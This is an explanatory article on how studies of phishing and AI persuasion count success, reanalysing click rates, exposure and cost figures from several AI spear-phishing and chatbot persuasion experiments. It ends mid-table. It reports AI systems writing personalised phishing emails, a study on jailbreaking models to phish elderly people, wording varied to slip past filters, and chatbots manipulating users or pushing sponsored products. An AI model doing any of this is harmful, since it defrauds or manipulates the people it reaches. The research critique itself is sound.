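# Choosing outcome measures for AI manipulation studies, from opening a message to real harm

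## The steps from a message to harm, and how each is counted

Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as someone the recipient trusts in order to get a password, a payment or access to a computer. Researchers usually study it by sending employees harmless imitations and recording who falls for them. Newer research examines how far AI systems can change what people believe or do, usually by having volunteers talk with a chatbot. Both kinds of study report how often the attempt worked, but they count very different events, such as an opened message, a click, a typed password, a changed opinion, a petition signature or a loss of money. A study's outcome measure is the event or score it counts as success or failure. The choice matters because the same message can look nearly harmless by one measure and alarming by another.

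The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, traced one attack to a phishing email sent to the shared mailbox of a company's accounts team. The email made it look as though a document needed urgent review. One employee forwarded it to a colleague who paid invoices. The colleague opened the email, then downloaded and ran the linked file, which installed malware and gave the attacker access to the workstation. The attacker later encrypted company systems that held personal information on up to 113,000 people, making the systems unusable.

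A researcher could stop counting at any of these points. One email was delivered, one workstation was infected at the point of entry, and the company lost access to the data of up to 113,000 people. Clicks are harder to count because the person who followed the link was not the person who first picked up the email. A count of clicks per recipient does not record when an employee passes a phishing email to someone more likely to fall for it.

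### The phishing chain

For phishing that goes after passwords, the usual chain has seven steps:

1. The attacker sends the message.
2. The mail system delivers it, unless a filter stops it.
3. The recipient sees it.
4. The recipient clicks the link.
5. The recipient types a username and password into the attacker's page (credential entry).
6. The attacker misuses the account.
7. Someone loses money.

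In malware emails like the one above, an installation takes the place of credential entry. Reporting is separate from this sequence, and a recipient can do it at any time after seeing the message, even after clicking. A quick report can stop the later steps for everyone else who received the same email.

Few studies follow the whole chain, partly because no single party sees all of it. The employer's mail server records deliveries, whoever runs the fake page records clicks, and the bank records fraud. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) linked visits to fraud by working with a large financial services company. Many phishing pages that imitated the company loaded images from its real website or sent victims there afterwards, so the company's web logs recorded the visits. Between October 2018 and September 2019, 7.42% of the visitors whom the company could match to an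 account later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.19 days after the visit. These visitors had already received a message, believed it enough to click, and reached the page, so the rate per email sent would be much lower.

### Rates and their denominators

A rate's numerator is the number of people (or emails) that reached a given step, and its denominator is the number the researcher compares it with. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023), written for the US standards agency, defines the click rate as the number of people who clicked divided by the total number sent the simulated email, and it uses the same denominator for the reporting rate. Researchers use many other denominators, and switching between them can change the figure by more than a factor of ten.

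*Multi-layered phishing mitigations* (2024), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a financial company of about 4,000 staff that received 1,800 malicious emails in one campaign. A filter stopped 1,750, and staff clicked on 14 of the 50 that reached inboxes. The malware failed 13 times because the device was up to date, and installed itself once. The click rate was 0.8% of emails sent, which reflects both the filter and the staff, or 28% of emails delivered, which reflects only the staff. Published click rates as far apart as 54% and 10% may not disagree, depending on, among other things, whether each is a share of emails sent or emails delivered.

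A conditional rate is the rate among those who reached the previous step. In the NCSC case, the rate of installation after a click was 1 in 14. Staff also reported 25 of the 50 delivered emails, some after clicking, so clicks and reports overlap.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, encountered the same overlap on a larger scale, in the logs of 192,840 simulated phishing emails that a university sent to 19,341 faculty and staff. Recipients clicked in 12.47% of cases and reported the email in 5.62%. Because one person can do both, the researchers added a separate measure for reporting without clicking. The open rate was 35.15%, and the credential submission rate was 2.99%. A conditional rate has to come from the same people at both steps, so dividing 2.99 by 12.47 does not give the share of clickers who submitted their credentials. The click rate covers all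 17 campaigns, but the credential rate covers only those in which the measure applied.

### The chain for a conversation

A persuasive conversation has a comparable chain: exposure (a person receives and attends to the conversation), a changed opinion, a stated intention, an action, and a consequence of the action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured several of these steps separately in one experiment. UK adults talked with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, on topics such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. Participants rated their support on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation, which gives an attitude outcome. The researchers then asked whether they wished to sign, which gives a stated intention. Those who agreed could enter their name and email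 address, and the researchers counted only people who completed every step as signers. This gives a behavioural outcome, meaning an observed action with some burden or consequence. The experiment did not measure whether any signature changed a policy.

A phishing victim must reach the fake page before typing a password into it, but people can sign a petition without changing their minds, because they may already agree with it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, while the effect on opinions was concentrated among people who did not. A researcher who treats opinion change as a required step when multiplying the rates together will therefore miss the many signers who skip it.

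People also drop out between intending to act and acting. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 92 studies of physical exercise and found a correlation of 0.41 between what people intended and what they did. That figure describes differences between people, so experiments that raise intentions are more relevant to a persuasion study. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine in Hong Kong* cites a review of 47 such experiments, in which medium-to-large changes in intention produced only small-to-medium changes in behaviour. Petitions and scams are quite different from exercise and health, so the gap may not be the same size, but it would be surprising if there were none.

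None of these outcomes shows how the change came about. The field uses the terms persuasion, manipulation and deception to describe that. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a set of experiments from Google DeepMind, defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that gets round or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts an AI system that offers facts to help someone make a good decision about their health with one that uses fear to pressure them into a bad one. A signature or a purchase looks the same whichever method was used, so Akbulut and colleagues count manipulative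 tactics separately from changes in belief and behaviour, and distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome.

### Controls and differences

Phishing studies can often report just the share of recipients who click, because people can't click on an email they didn't receive. Studies that measure whether a conversation leads people to sign a petition need a control condition, because some people would sign anyway. The control group goes through a comparable experience without the part being tested, and the effect is the difference in signing rates between the groups.

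The measured effect depends heavily on what the control group does. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, control participants chatted with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling, so the measured effect includes the effect of simply hearing the case for the petition. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, they read static cards that already favoured one side. This is a harder test, because the conversation has to do better than slanted text to show an effect. The same chatbot would probably show a smaller effect in the second design.

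Researchers can then express the difference by subtracting one rate from the other, which gives an absolute difference in percentage points, or by dividing one by the other, which gives a relative difference. If 10% of a control group and 20% of the treated group sign, the absolute difference is 10 points and the relative difference is a doubling. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% is also a doubling, but the absolute difference is only 0.1 points, or one extra signature per thousand people. Hackenburg and colleagues report absolute effects, with conversations raising signing by 12.8 points in their first study and 19.7 in their second. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, a relative measure. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the odds ratio is the treated group's odds divided by the control group's. Going from 10% to 20% gives an odds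 ratio of 2.25, which a reader could mistake for "more than twice as likely" when the probability has exactly doubled. Comparing an odds ratio with an effect in percentage points requires knowing the control group's rate.

### The chain formula

The steps combine into one expression for expected harm:

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k \times L$$

Here *N* is the number of people targeted, each *p* is the probability of a step given that the one before it happened, and *L* is the mean loss among those who reach the end. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a version of this formula for AI-assisted cyberattacks. They point out that multiplying the step probabilities follows from the chain rule of probability. The steps need not be independent, because each probability is already conditional on the earlier ones.

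Some invented numbers show it at work. An attacker targets 1,000 people.

| Step | Probability, given the step before | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 80% | 800 |
| Seen | 50% | 400 |
| Clicked | 10% | 40 |
| Credentials entered | 25% | 10 |
| Account misused | 40% | 4 |
| Money lost | 50% | 2 |

With a mean loss of £3,000, the expected harm is £6,000, or £6 per person targeted. The click rate is 4% among those targeted, 5% among those who received the email and 10% among those who saw it.

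Suppose a better lure (the story or pretext in the message) doubles the number of clickers to 80. Harm doubles only if the new clickers behave like the old ones afterwards, and they may well be warier, since the old lure did not tempt them. If just 2 of the 40 extra clickers enter their credentials, the total who do so rises from 10 to 12, and expected harm rises by only 20%, to £7,200, although clicks have doubled. Or suppose that, with the old lure, one recipient reports the email early and the company resets all ten passwords before the attacker can use them. Harm then falls to zero, although the click rate is unchanged.

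Anterola and colleagues calculate the harm AI adds by subtracting the harm without AI from the harm with it, then summing over the routes an attack can take. AI can raise the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds, or the damage per success. A phishing experiment that compares click rates helps estimate the chance of success but not the number of attempts, even though the main effect of cheap automated writing might be to increase attempts.

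The formula also works for persuasion, with votes in place of losses. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, split the process into receiving a message and accepting it. In their survey experiment, where participants had no choice about exposure, a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points a month later. Outside the survey, an advertisement offering a dollar for a chat reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations (0.9%) in which the person said at least two things. The researchers estimate that showing the same advertisement to 130 million Americans would yield 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 votes. This estimate assumes the 5-point effect found in paid survey participants, who the researchers say may be more persuadable than the typical American.

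The formula assumes that each step either succeeds or fails, a simplification that *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) acknowledges in its own models. The formula therefore cannot represent a half-successful intrusion that raises the cost of recovery. Opinions fit even less well, because a move from 40 to 48 on a hundred-point scale counts as an event only once someone picks a cut-off.

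### Three questions a measure can serve

Much of the disagreement about which outcome measure is best arises because people are asking different questions. To find out whether a model *can* manipulate people, it is often right to use an early measure, with participants guaranteed to see the model's messages. Otherwise, filters, inattention and bank security would obscure the model's effect. Such a test needs a good control condition to measure efficacy, which is how much the model changes beliefs or actions compared with that control. Researchers have to use the transcripts to make a separate count of propensity, which is how often the model attempts manipulation, whether or not it works.

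To find out whether a safeguard helped, researchers need to compare outcomes with and without it, and to count at a step the safeguard can affect. In the NCSC case, software updates stopped 13 of the 14 infections that clicks would otherwise have caused, but a click rate would not measure that effect. The choice is less clear for staff training, which can affect different steps. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of phishing training at a company, counted a failure only if an employee fell for the phish, not if they only clicked. Training that teaches people to stop at the login page would reduce the failures counted this way but not the number of clicks. Training that gets people to report phishing would need a third measure, and the NCSC's *Phishing attacks* guidance advises organisations to count reports as well as clicks.

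How much harm to expect is the hardest question to answer, because it needs every term in the formula. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), for example, sets out a full scenario in which criminals use targeted phishing against a large US company, with a conditional probability for each step and a figure for the damage, but evaluates only the malware step. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, intend their approach to cover harmful manipulation too, but have done most of their testing on cyberattacks. They criticize AI companies' safety frameworks for setting thresholds for what a model can do and not for the risk itself.

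Anterola and colleagues find both kinds of threshold in the companies' 2025 rules on cyber risk. OpenAI's rule depended on the model's abilities, and Google DeepMind's depended on "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, even if the two companies agreed on every measurement.

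## Opens, delivery and exposure

A recipient has to see a message before clicking on it, but this is much harder to observe than delivery or the click. Researchers and marketers usually rely on the open, a record that a mail program loaded an image.

### How an open gets into the log

To track opens, the sender of an email adds an invisible one-pixel image, stored on the sender's server under a different file name for each recipient. When a recipient opens the message, their mail program requests the file and the server logs the request. Word to the Wise's *Apple MPP* (2021) explains that bulk-mail companies call this match between a file name and a recipient "an Open". The same request can reveal when and how often someone opened the message, whether they forwarded it, and their device's internet address, according to Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy*.

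Tracking opens through image downloads works if mail programs load images only when someone opens the message. In June 2021, Apple announced Mail Privacy Protection. When it is on, Apple writes, its Mail program downloads images in the background by default, "regardless of whether you engage with the email". The sender's server then logs an open for a message the recipient may never look at. A security scanner that downloads images while inspecting a message would create the same false record.

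The feature may not work this way on every device. Mike Cardwell tested it on two iPhones and reported the results in *Apple's "Protect Mail Activity" Doesn't Work*. Even when a message had sat unopened for hours, the phones loaded its images only when he opened it. Apple told him the feature was working as expected. A test of two phones is weak evidence about other devices, but it is a reason not to treat every open from an Apple device as false.

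Open tracking can also miss people who read the message. Cardwell recommends a setting that blocks all remote content, which lets a person read the text of an email without the sender's server receiving any request. Some people who use a virtual private network (VPN) will also go uncounted. Apple's *If you see 'Unable to load remote content privately'* explains that Mail may hold images back for these users until they tap a button.

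How far these errors distort an open rate depends on which software the recipients use. Let *r* be the true share who open the message, *a* the share whose software loads images automatically, and *b* the share of everyone else who block images. If these groups are equally likely to open the message, then

$$\text{recorded open rate} = a + (1-a)\,r\,(1-b)$$

Suppose 30% of recipients really open an email and 10% block images. In an organisation where no software loads images automatically, the recorded open rate is 27%. In one where 40% of recipients have software that does, the recorded rate is 56%, although people behaved identically. A correction factor from one organisation would therefore be of little use in another with different devices.

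Randomised comparisons are more reliable, because both groups should have a similar mix of devices, but they understate differences. If a different subject line raises the true open rate from 30% to 40%, the recorded rate in the second organisation rises from 56.2% to 61.6%, about half the true increase.

False opens also affect any rate that uses opens as its denominator. If 300 of 1,000 recipients read an email and 60 click, the click rate among readers is 20%. Dividing the same 60 clicks by 562 recorded opens gives 11%, which makes the staff seem about half as easy to fool as they are. Bird, an email company, says in its guide *Apple Mail Privacy Protection's Impact on Email* that its software flags opens that Apple's servers triggered in advance. Researchers can exclude recipients with flagged opens, but some of those recipients did read the message.

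### Turning off the spam filter

Many phishing studies avoid part of this problem by making sure their messages arrive. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of simulated phishing at UCSD Health, a large healthcare organisation in California. Its security team set up Microsoft Office 365 rules to let the simulated emails through. In two of the months, the rules for one group of employees were wrong, and Office 365 quarantined nearly all of that group's messages. The researchers excluded those groups' data for the affected months.

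That was the right decision for a study of whether training helps employees resist phishing, because an employee who never receives the email gives no information about that. But the excluded groups are more informative than the rest of the study about how many of these emails would normally reach staff. Even those groups are an imperfect guide to real attacks, because the emails came from a commercial template library, and a determined attacker could keep rewriting a message until one version got through.

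Ho and colleagues also removed anyone who never logged in to Office 365 during the study, because nobody opens email sent to an inactive account. This too makes the result a better measure of how active employees respond, but less useful for estimating how many emails an attacker would have to send.

Exempting messages from the filter can also change which lure looks most dangerous. In this study, the share of recipients who clicked ranged from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy. As an invented example, suppose one lure gets clicks from 30% of the people who receive it, but the filter lets through only 2% of the emails that use it. A second lure gets clicks from 10% of recipients, and the filter lets through 20% of its emails. Per thousand emails sent, the first lure gets 6 clicks and the second gets 20. A study with the filter off would rank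 the first lure higher. It would also miss one of the more important ways AI might help phishers, which is by varying the wording of each message enough to get more of them past the filter.

### Paid conversations and voluntary ones

Researchers make a similar choice when they recruit people to talk to a chatbot in AI persuasion experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 4,055 people discuss UK policy issues in text chats, with either an AI system or a human trying to persuade them. The AI moved their agreement about 13 points more than a neutral chat did. The persuasive conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers describe these conditions as "demanding to reproduce outside a paid-survey context" and add that people who would not choose to take part might respond differently.

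Field studies give some idea of how many people would respond to an invitation to talk with a chatbot. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities to invite users whose comments had been removed as toxic. The chatbot was designed to make them reconsider their behaviour, and 12% responded to the invitation. Many of the conversations were thoughtful, and some users expressed remorse, but there was no significant change in toxic behaviour over the following month compared with a control group that had agreed to take part but did not chat.

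The experiment shows that the people who engage with a chatbot can be the ones who least need to. Foote and colleagues found that users with a more hostile history were less likely to have positive conversations, and suggest that the chatbot may have worked best on people who were unlikely to post toxic comments anyway. When willingness to talk is related to persuadability, an effect measured on volunteers can't be assumed to hold for everyone else. The experiment doesn't show that chatbots fail to persuade outside the laboratory. It ran from August 2023 to April 2024 with much weaker models than today's, and giving up a habit of insulting people is harder than changing a survey answer.

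It is less clear that people avoid political conversations because the other party is an AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described a campaign contact to 3,600 people in the US and UK, varying whether it came from a human or a chatbot and whether it aimed to inform or persuade. People judged the chatbot version worse on five of six outcomes, including its acceptability and the threat it posed to their freedom to decide. The exception was their willingness to take part. Respondents only imagined the contact, though, and may respond differently to a real one.

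### What exposure does to the effect, and to the price

The effect on everyone targeted is the share exposed multiplied by the effect on those exposed, assuming that the message does nothing to people who never receive it. In the advertising test by Chen and colleagues, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the dollar offer had a conversation. Multiplying that share by the 5-point lasting effect from their survey experiment gives

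$$\frac{73}{8{,}253} \times 5 \text{ points} \approx 0.04 \text{ points}$$

That is about one changed opinion for every 2,300 people who saw the advertisement. This may be higher than usual, because a university ran the advertisements, which probably raised the response rate.

Chen and colleagues then worked out what it would cost to change one voter's mind. They tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to the chatbot and compared them with an unskippable YouTube video ad.

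| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisement on Meta offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site for paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube video advertisement | $0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot's apparent cost advantage depends on unequal assumptions, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect in the real world, but that a video advertisement would keep only 1% of its survey effect. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%. Using the median would cut the cost of persuading a voter by video from $100 to about $7, far below any of the chatbot figures. The table is better evidence that recruitment is a large part of the chatbot's cost than that chatbots are the cheaper way to win votes.

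The $53 figure also depends on how exposure is defined. It is based on all 102 people who said at least one thing to the chatbot. Counting only the 73 who said at least two things raises it to about $74. The 5-point effect comes from the survey experiments, where the median conversation had four turns from the participant.

The number of people who can be recruited cheaply is also limited. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes on these assumptions. YouTube estimated that a month of video advertising could reach 42 million people, which would gain 21,000 votes even at the pessimistic 1% figure.

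### Reach against persuasiveness

Ben Tappin's essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) generalizes this point. A message's total effect depends on how many people it reaches and how much it moves each of them, but reach varies far more than persuasiveness. High-exposure content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while highly persuasive messages are rarely that many times as persuasive as average ones. An average message with a huge audience will therefore usually have a larger total effect than a highly persuasive message with a typical audience.

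The results from Hackenburg and colleagues fit this well. Their weakest persuaders, randomly chosen members of the public, moved opinions by 4.7 points, and the AI moved them by about 13. That gap is large for persuasion research but less than a factor of three. In the advertising example, doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would raise the average effect on everyone targeted from 0.04 to 0.09 points, while raising the share who talk to it from 0.9% to 12%, the response rate on Reddit, would raise that effect to 0.6 points.

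Tappin's argument is about mass persuasion and transfers poorly to fraud. An attacker who needs one employee in an accounts team to open one file does not need a large audience, so a modest rise in the chance of fooling a well-chosen target can matter more than reaching another million people.

The best reply to the exposure argument is that many people already use chatbots, so nobody has to buy an advertisement or offer them a dollar to start a conversation. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users across six chatbots in March 2025, and warn that their conclusion could change as use grows. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, including about politics.

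Persuasion might enter a conversation that the user began for another reason, such as shopping. People who ask a chatbot what to buy seek out its recommendations, whereas a campaign would have to pay to reach them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a chatbot that promoted sponsored products to participants who were choosing what to buy. When the researchers told participants about the promotion in advance and labelled the sponsored products, 55.5% still chose one, compared with about 61% without the warning, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because these were study participants, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary users would follow such a recommendation.

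Everyday chatbots do seem to remove the cost of recruitment, but mainly for the companies that run them and anyone who can pay those companies for influence. A political campaign or a scammer without that access still has to find people willing to talk. People can also use a chatbot, for example to get a recipe, without being exposed to a 14-minute argument about immigration policy. To estimate the effect of everyday use, researchers would need to know what share of ordinary conversations touch on the subject and how often the same person returns to it. Frequency matters because the effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single paid conversation cannot show whether regular use would renew that effect or whether people would stop responding to the arguments.

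## Clicks on a link

Phishing researchers usually measure success by counting clicks. They log clicks much as they log opens, except that each recipient's unique address belongs to a link instead of an image. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ended each address with a random 22-character string, which let them count clicks anonymously. Commercial platforms can collect more. The one Ho and colleagues used also logged which network a click came from and how long the person stayed on the page that followed.

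Clicks probably became the standard measure for practical reasons. Unlike opens, they can be recorded even if a mail program doesn't load images. They are also more common than password entry, so a study needs fewer people. For example, if a training course halves the click rate from 10% to 5%, a study needs about 430 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If a quarter of clickers enter a password, the same course would reduce password entry from 2.5% to 1.25%, and the study would need about 1,840 people per group to have the same chance of detecting that fall.

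Counting clicks also spares researchers from handling real passwords, and it fits the way many companies train their staff. In embedded training, the link in a simulated phishing email leads straight to a lesson, so the employer's system has to detect the click anyway. Using a common measure lets researchers compare their results with earlier ones, which is why Rozema and Davis (2025) chose standard measures such as the click rate in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*.

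### Clicks made by software

A server log records requests for a web address, but a request may not have come from a person. Mail security systems follow links to check where they lead, as do some antivirus programs and browser extensions.

In two of the early months of Ho and colleagues' study, Office 365 visited links in the simulated emails for some campaigns because the security team had not correctly set the option that prevents this. The researchers deleted every click that came from a Microsoft network. This kept the employees' own clicks, and employees no longer counted as having failed if only Microsoft's crawler had followed the link.

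This works when the crawler comes from a network that researchers can recognise. It would miss a scanner running on the employee's own computer, and it could delete a real click if the employee was browsing through a Microsoft network.

Automated clicks distort results most when the true click rate is low. If a scanner follows 2% of links at random, a lure that fools 2% of people will seem to fool almost 4%, while one that fools 30% will seem to fool 31.4%. Rozema and Davis acknowledge that they could not rule out automated clicks, but argue that their large sample reduces the problem. A large sample reduces random variation, but not the bias from a scanner that adds clicks at a steady rate. As with false opens, random assignment protects better against this.

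### AI and human experts with 101 volunteers

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could match human experts at spear phishing, or phishing with messages tailored to the recipient. The study recruited 101 people around universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work, and expected targeted marketing emails. An AI tool searched for public information about each person in the AI groups and wrote them an email, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the text.

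The published percentages imply these counts:

| Email | People who clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human expert | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| AI with human edits | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the data. For the AI group, the usual approximation for the margin on either side is

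$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{26}} \approx 0.19$$

or 19 percentage points. The table uses the Wilson method, which is more accurate for small groups but gives much the same answer here.

The AI emails clearly did better than the control email, by 42 points (interval about 20 to 65). The evidence that AI performed "on par with human experts" is much weaker. The two rates are almost identical, but the interval for the difference runs from AI being 28 points worse to 27 points better. The researchers calculated that they needed 100 to 125 participants, assuming a large effect. Detecting a 10-point gap between AI and human experts would take about 375 people in each of those two groups.

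Even those intervals leave out a source of uncertainty, because everyone in the human expert group received the same email, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects. The experiment therefore compares AI with one email by human experts, and a different one might have done much better or worse. A formatting mistake also made the link run past the intended words to the end of the email in 11 of the 24 copies. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The numbers are too small to show that the mistake affected clicks, but without it the click rate for the human experts' email might have been lower.

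The control email was a weak comparison. Heiding and colleagues started with spam from their own inboxes and revised it until email programs stopped blocking it. The resulting email advertised a $320 research workshop, whereas the sample AI email they published invited the recipient to collaborate on research. The workshop's start date was February 2024, while the human expert's email gave an application deadline in November 2024. If both emails went out at about the same time, the workshop was already over. The 42-point difference therefore reflects a better offer as well as better personalisation.

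The volunteers' click rates may also be too high or too low for other people. Someone who has signed up to receive marketing emails has a reason to click on them, which would make the rates too high. But only 60 of the 101 showed any activity after signing up, and Heiding and colleagues suggest that some rarely checked their email, which would make the rates too low. Dividing the 44 clicks by 60 would not correct for this, because the researchers counted people as active if they clicked or claimed their reward within a week. The 60 therefore include everyone who clicked but leave out people who read the email, ignored it and didn't claim the reward.

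Heiding and Lermen (2025) found a far lower rate in a later experiment, reported in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*. They sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, up to three each, and recorded 12 clicks, or 4.5% of emails and 11% of people. These volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which the researchers think may have made them more cautious. One of the lures offered free coffee at a charity event, which is very different from an offer of research work tailored to someone's field.

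### The claim of fifty times more profit

Heiding and colleagues also estimated that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, and repeated the claim in the journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026). Their model can be written as

$$\text{profit per hour} = \frac{p\,q\,m - C}{t} - w$$

where *p* is the click rate, *q* the chance that a click leads to money, *m* the money from each success, *C* the computing and domain costs per email, *t* the hours of human work per email, and *w* the hourly wage the attacker gives up. The experiment measured *p*. Most of the other values came from outside it or from the researchers' own estimates.

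The scenario closest to the claim uses Russian wages and the highest value of *q*. It gives a profit of $338.60 an hour for AI and $6.10 for human experts, a ratio of about 55. The click rates were the same, so the difference comes almost entirely from *t*, which is one minute for AI and 30 minutes for a human. The ratio is about 30 before subtracting wages. Subtracting them removes nearly half of the human expert's hourly income but hardly affects AI's, which raises the ratio to about 55.

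The 30-minute figure is the weak point, because the model counts half an hour for every recipient although the experts wrote one email for the whole group. Dividing the half hour among the 24 recipients gives 1.25 minutes each and raises the human profit to about $274 an hour, only a fifth less than AI's. Heiding and colleagues argue, reasonably, that one email would not suit a larger and more varied audience, but an attacker could write a separate email for each department and still spend far less than 30 minutes per person.

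The value of *q* is just as uncertain. The researchers lacked good data on phishing, so they used the rates at which legitimate businesses turn clicks into sales, which range from 0.6% to 7.9%. With the lowest rate and American wages, the AI phisher loses $11.20 an hour compared with taking an ordinary job. With the median rate and Russian wages, the human expert loses $2 an hour, so there is no meaningful ratio. The hourly figures also exclude the estimated $16,120 cost of building the AI tool. To recover that cost, an attacker would need 2,859 targets in the most favourable scenario and 54,123 in the least favourable one with Russian wages.

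AI very likely makes tailored phishing cheaper, since it removes most of the labour. The figure of 50 depends on how the model counts that labour, and the click data provide little support for it.

### Recalculating an "almost triple" effect

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on 7,741 employees of a German university. They searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information linked to 4,010 of the addresses. They sent AI-personalised emails to 3,310 of these employees, and a researcher wrote individual emails to another 100. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, a password message written by a human or a survey invitation written by AI. The university had warned its staff a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming, and the emails bypassed its spam filter.

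The published click rates were 10.0% for the AI-personalised emails, 3.7% and 4.1% for the two generic emails, and 24.2% for the hand-written ones. Czybik and colleagues conclude in their abstract that AI spear phishing "almost triples the click rate".

The comparison has two problems. The smaller one is that the denominators differ. The 10.0% is 330 clicks divided by the 3,310 emails sent, while the generic rates divide by emails delivered. Dividing by the 3,177 personalised emails delivered gives 10.4%, so the mismatch slightly understated the effect.

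The larger problem is that the two sets of emails went to different kinds of people. Personalised emails went only to people with public information online, but 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without any. Those people clicked on 3.6% of generic emails, compared with 5.9% for people who did have information online. The reason is unclear, but a smaller share of the emails sent to people without public information was delivered, so perhaps more of their accounts had fallen out of use.

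Fortunately, the researchers had randomly chosen 600 people with public information to receive generic emails. The appendix gives their results separately, which makes a fairer comparison possible:

| Recipients | AI-personalised | Generic, both kinds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 144 of 3,653 (3.9%) | 2.6 |
| People with public information | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |
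| – least information | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| – medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| – most information | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |

Among comparable people, personalised emails got 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones (95% confidence interval about 1.2 to 2.5). The advantage is probably real, but it is smaller than "almost triple". The paper also gives a more precise factor of 2.74. That figure matches the ratio of clicks only if the hand-written emails, which did much better, count as personalised.

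The advantage nearly disappears for people with the most information about them online. Czybik and colleagues suggest that when the AI had more material, it paraphrased more and kept fewer specific details, which made the emails less convincing. People with the most information clicked on generic emails about as often as people with the least, which fits this explanation but supports it only weakly, because each of those groups had only 10 clicks.

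Some of the remaining advantage may come from the emails' topics rather than from personalisation. The AI-personalised emails were mostly about topics such as conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones were about a password and a survey. Isolating the effect of personalisation would have required sending some people a generic conference invitation.

The hand-written emails allow a better comparison, because they used the same senders as the AI's emails and covered similar topics. A senior security researcher spent five minutes researching each person and two minutes writing. Of the 99 people who received these emails, 24 clicked, giving an interval of about 17% to 34%. The human clearly outperformed the AI in this experiment, whereas Heiding and colleagues found no difference.

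One likely reason is that Czybik and colleagues used small open models that ran on their own hardware; a small trial with ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets. Another is that their human author wrote a separate email to each person. Neither experiment is much evidence of how the best models of late 2026 compare with human experts, since both used much weaker models.

A higher click rate also doesn't necessarily make a human author more useful to an attacker. An AI-personalised email cost about three cents, or roughly 30 cents per click, while the human author spent about 29 minutes per click.

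### The lure matters more than the training

The study by Ho and colleagues helps explain why click rates differ so much between experiments. They randomly assigned 19,789 hospital employees to one of four kinds of embedded training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked. The employees received different lures in different months, so the researchers could compare the effects of the training and the message.

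| Lure | All recipients | Control group | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Account login | 1.9% | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
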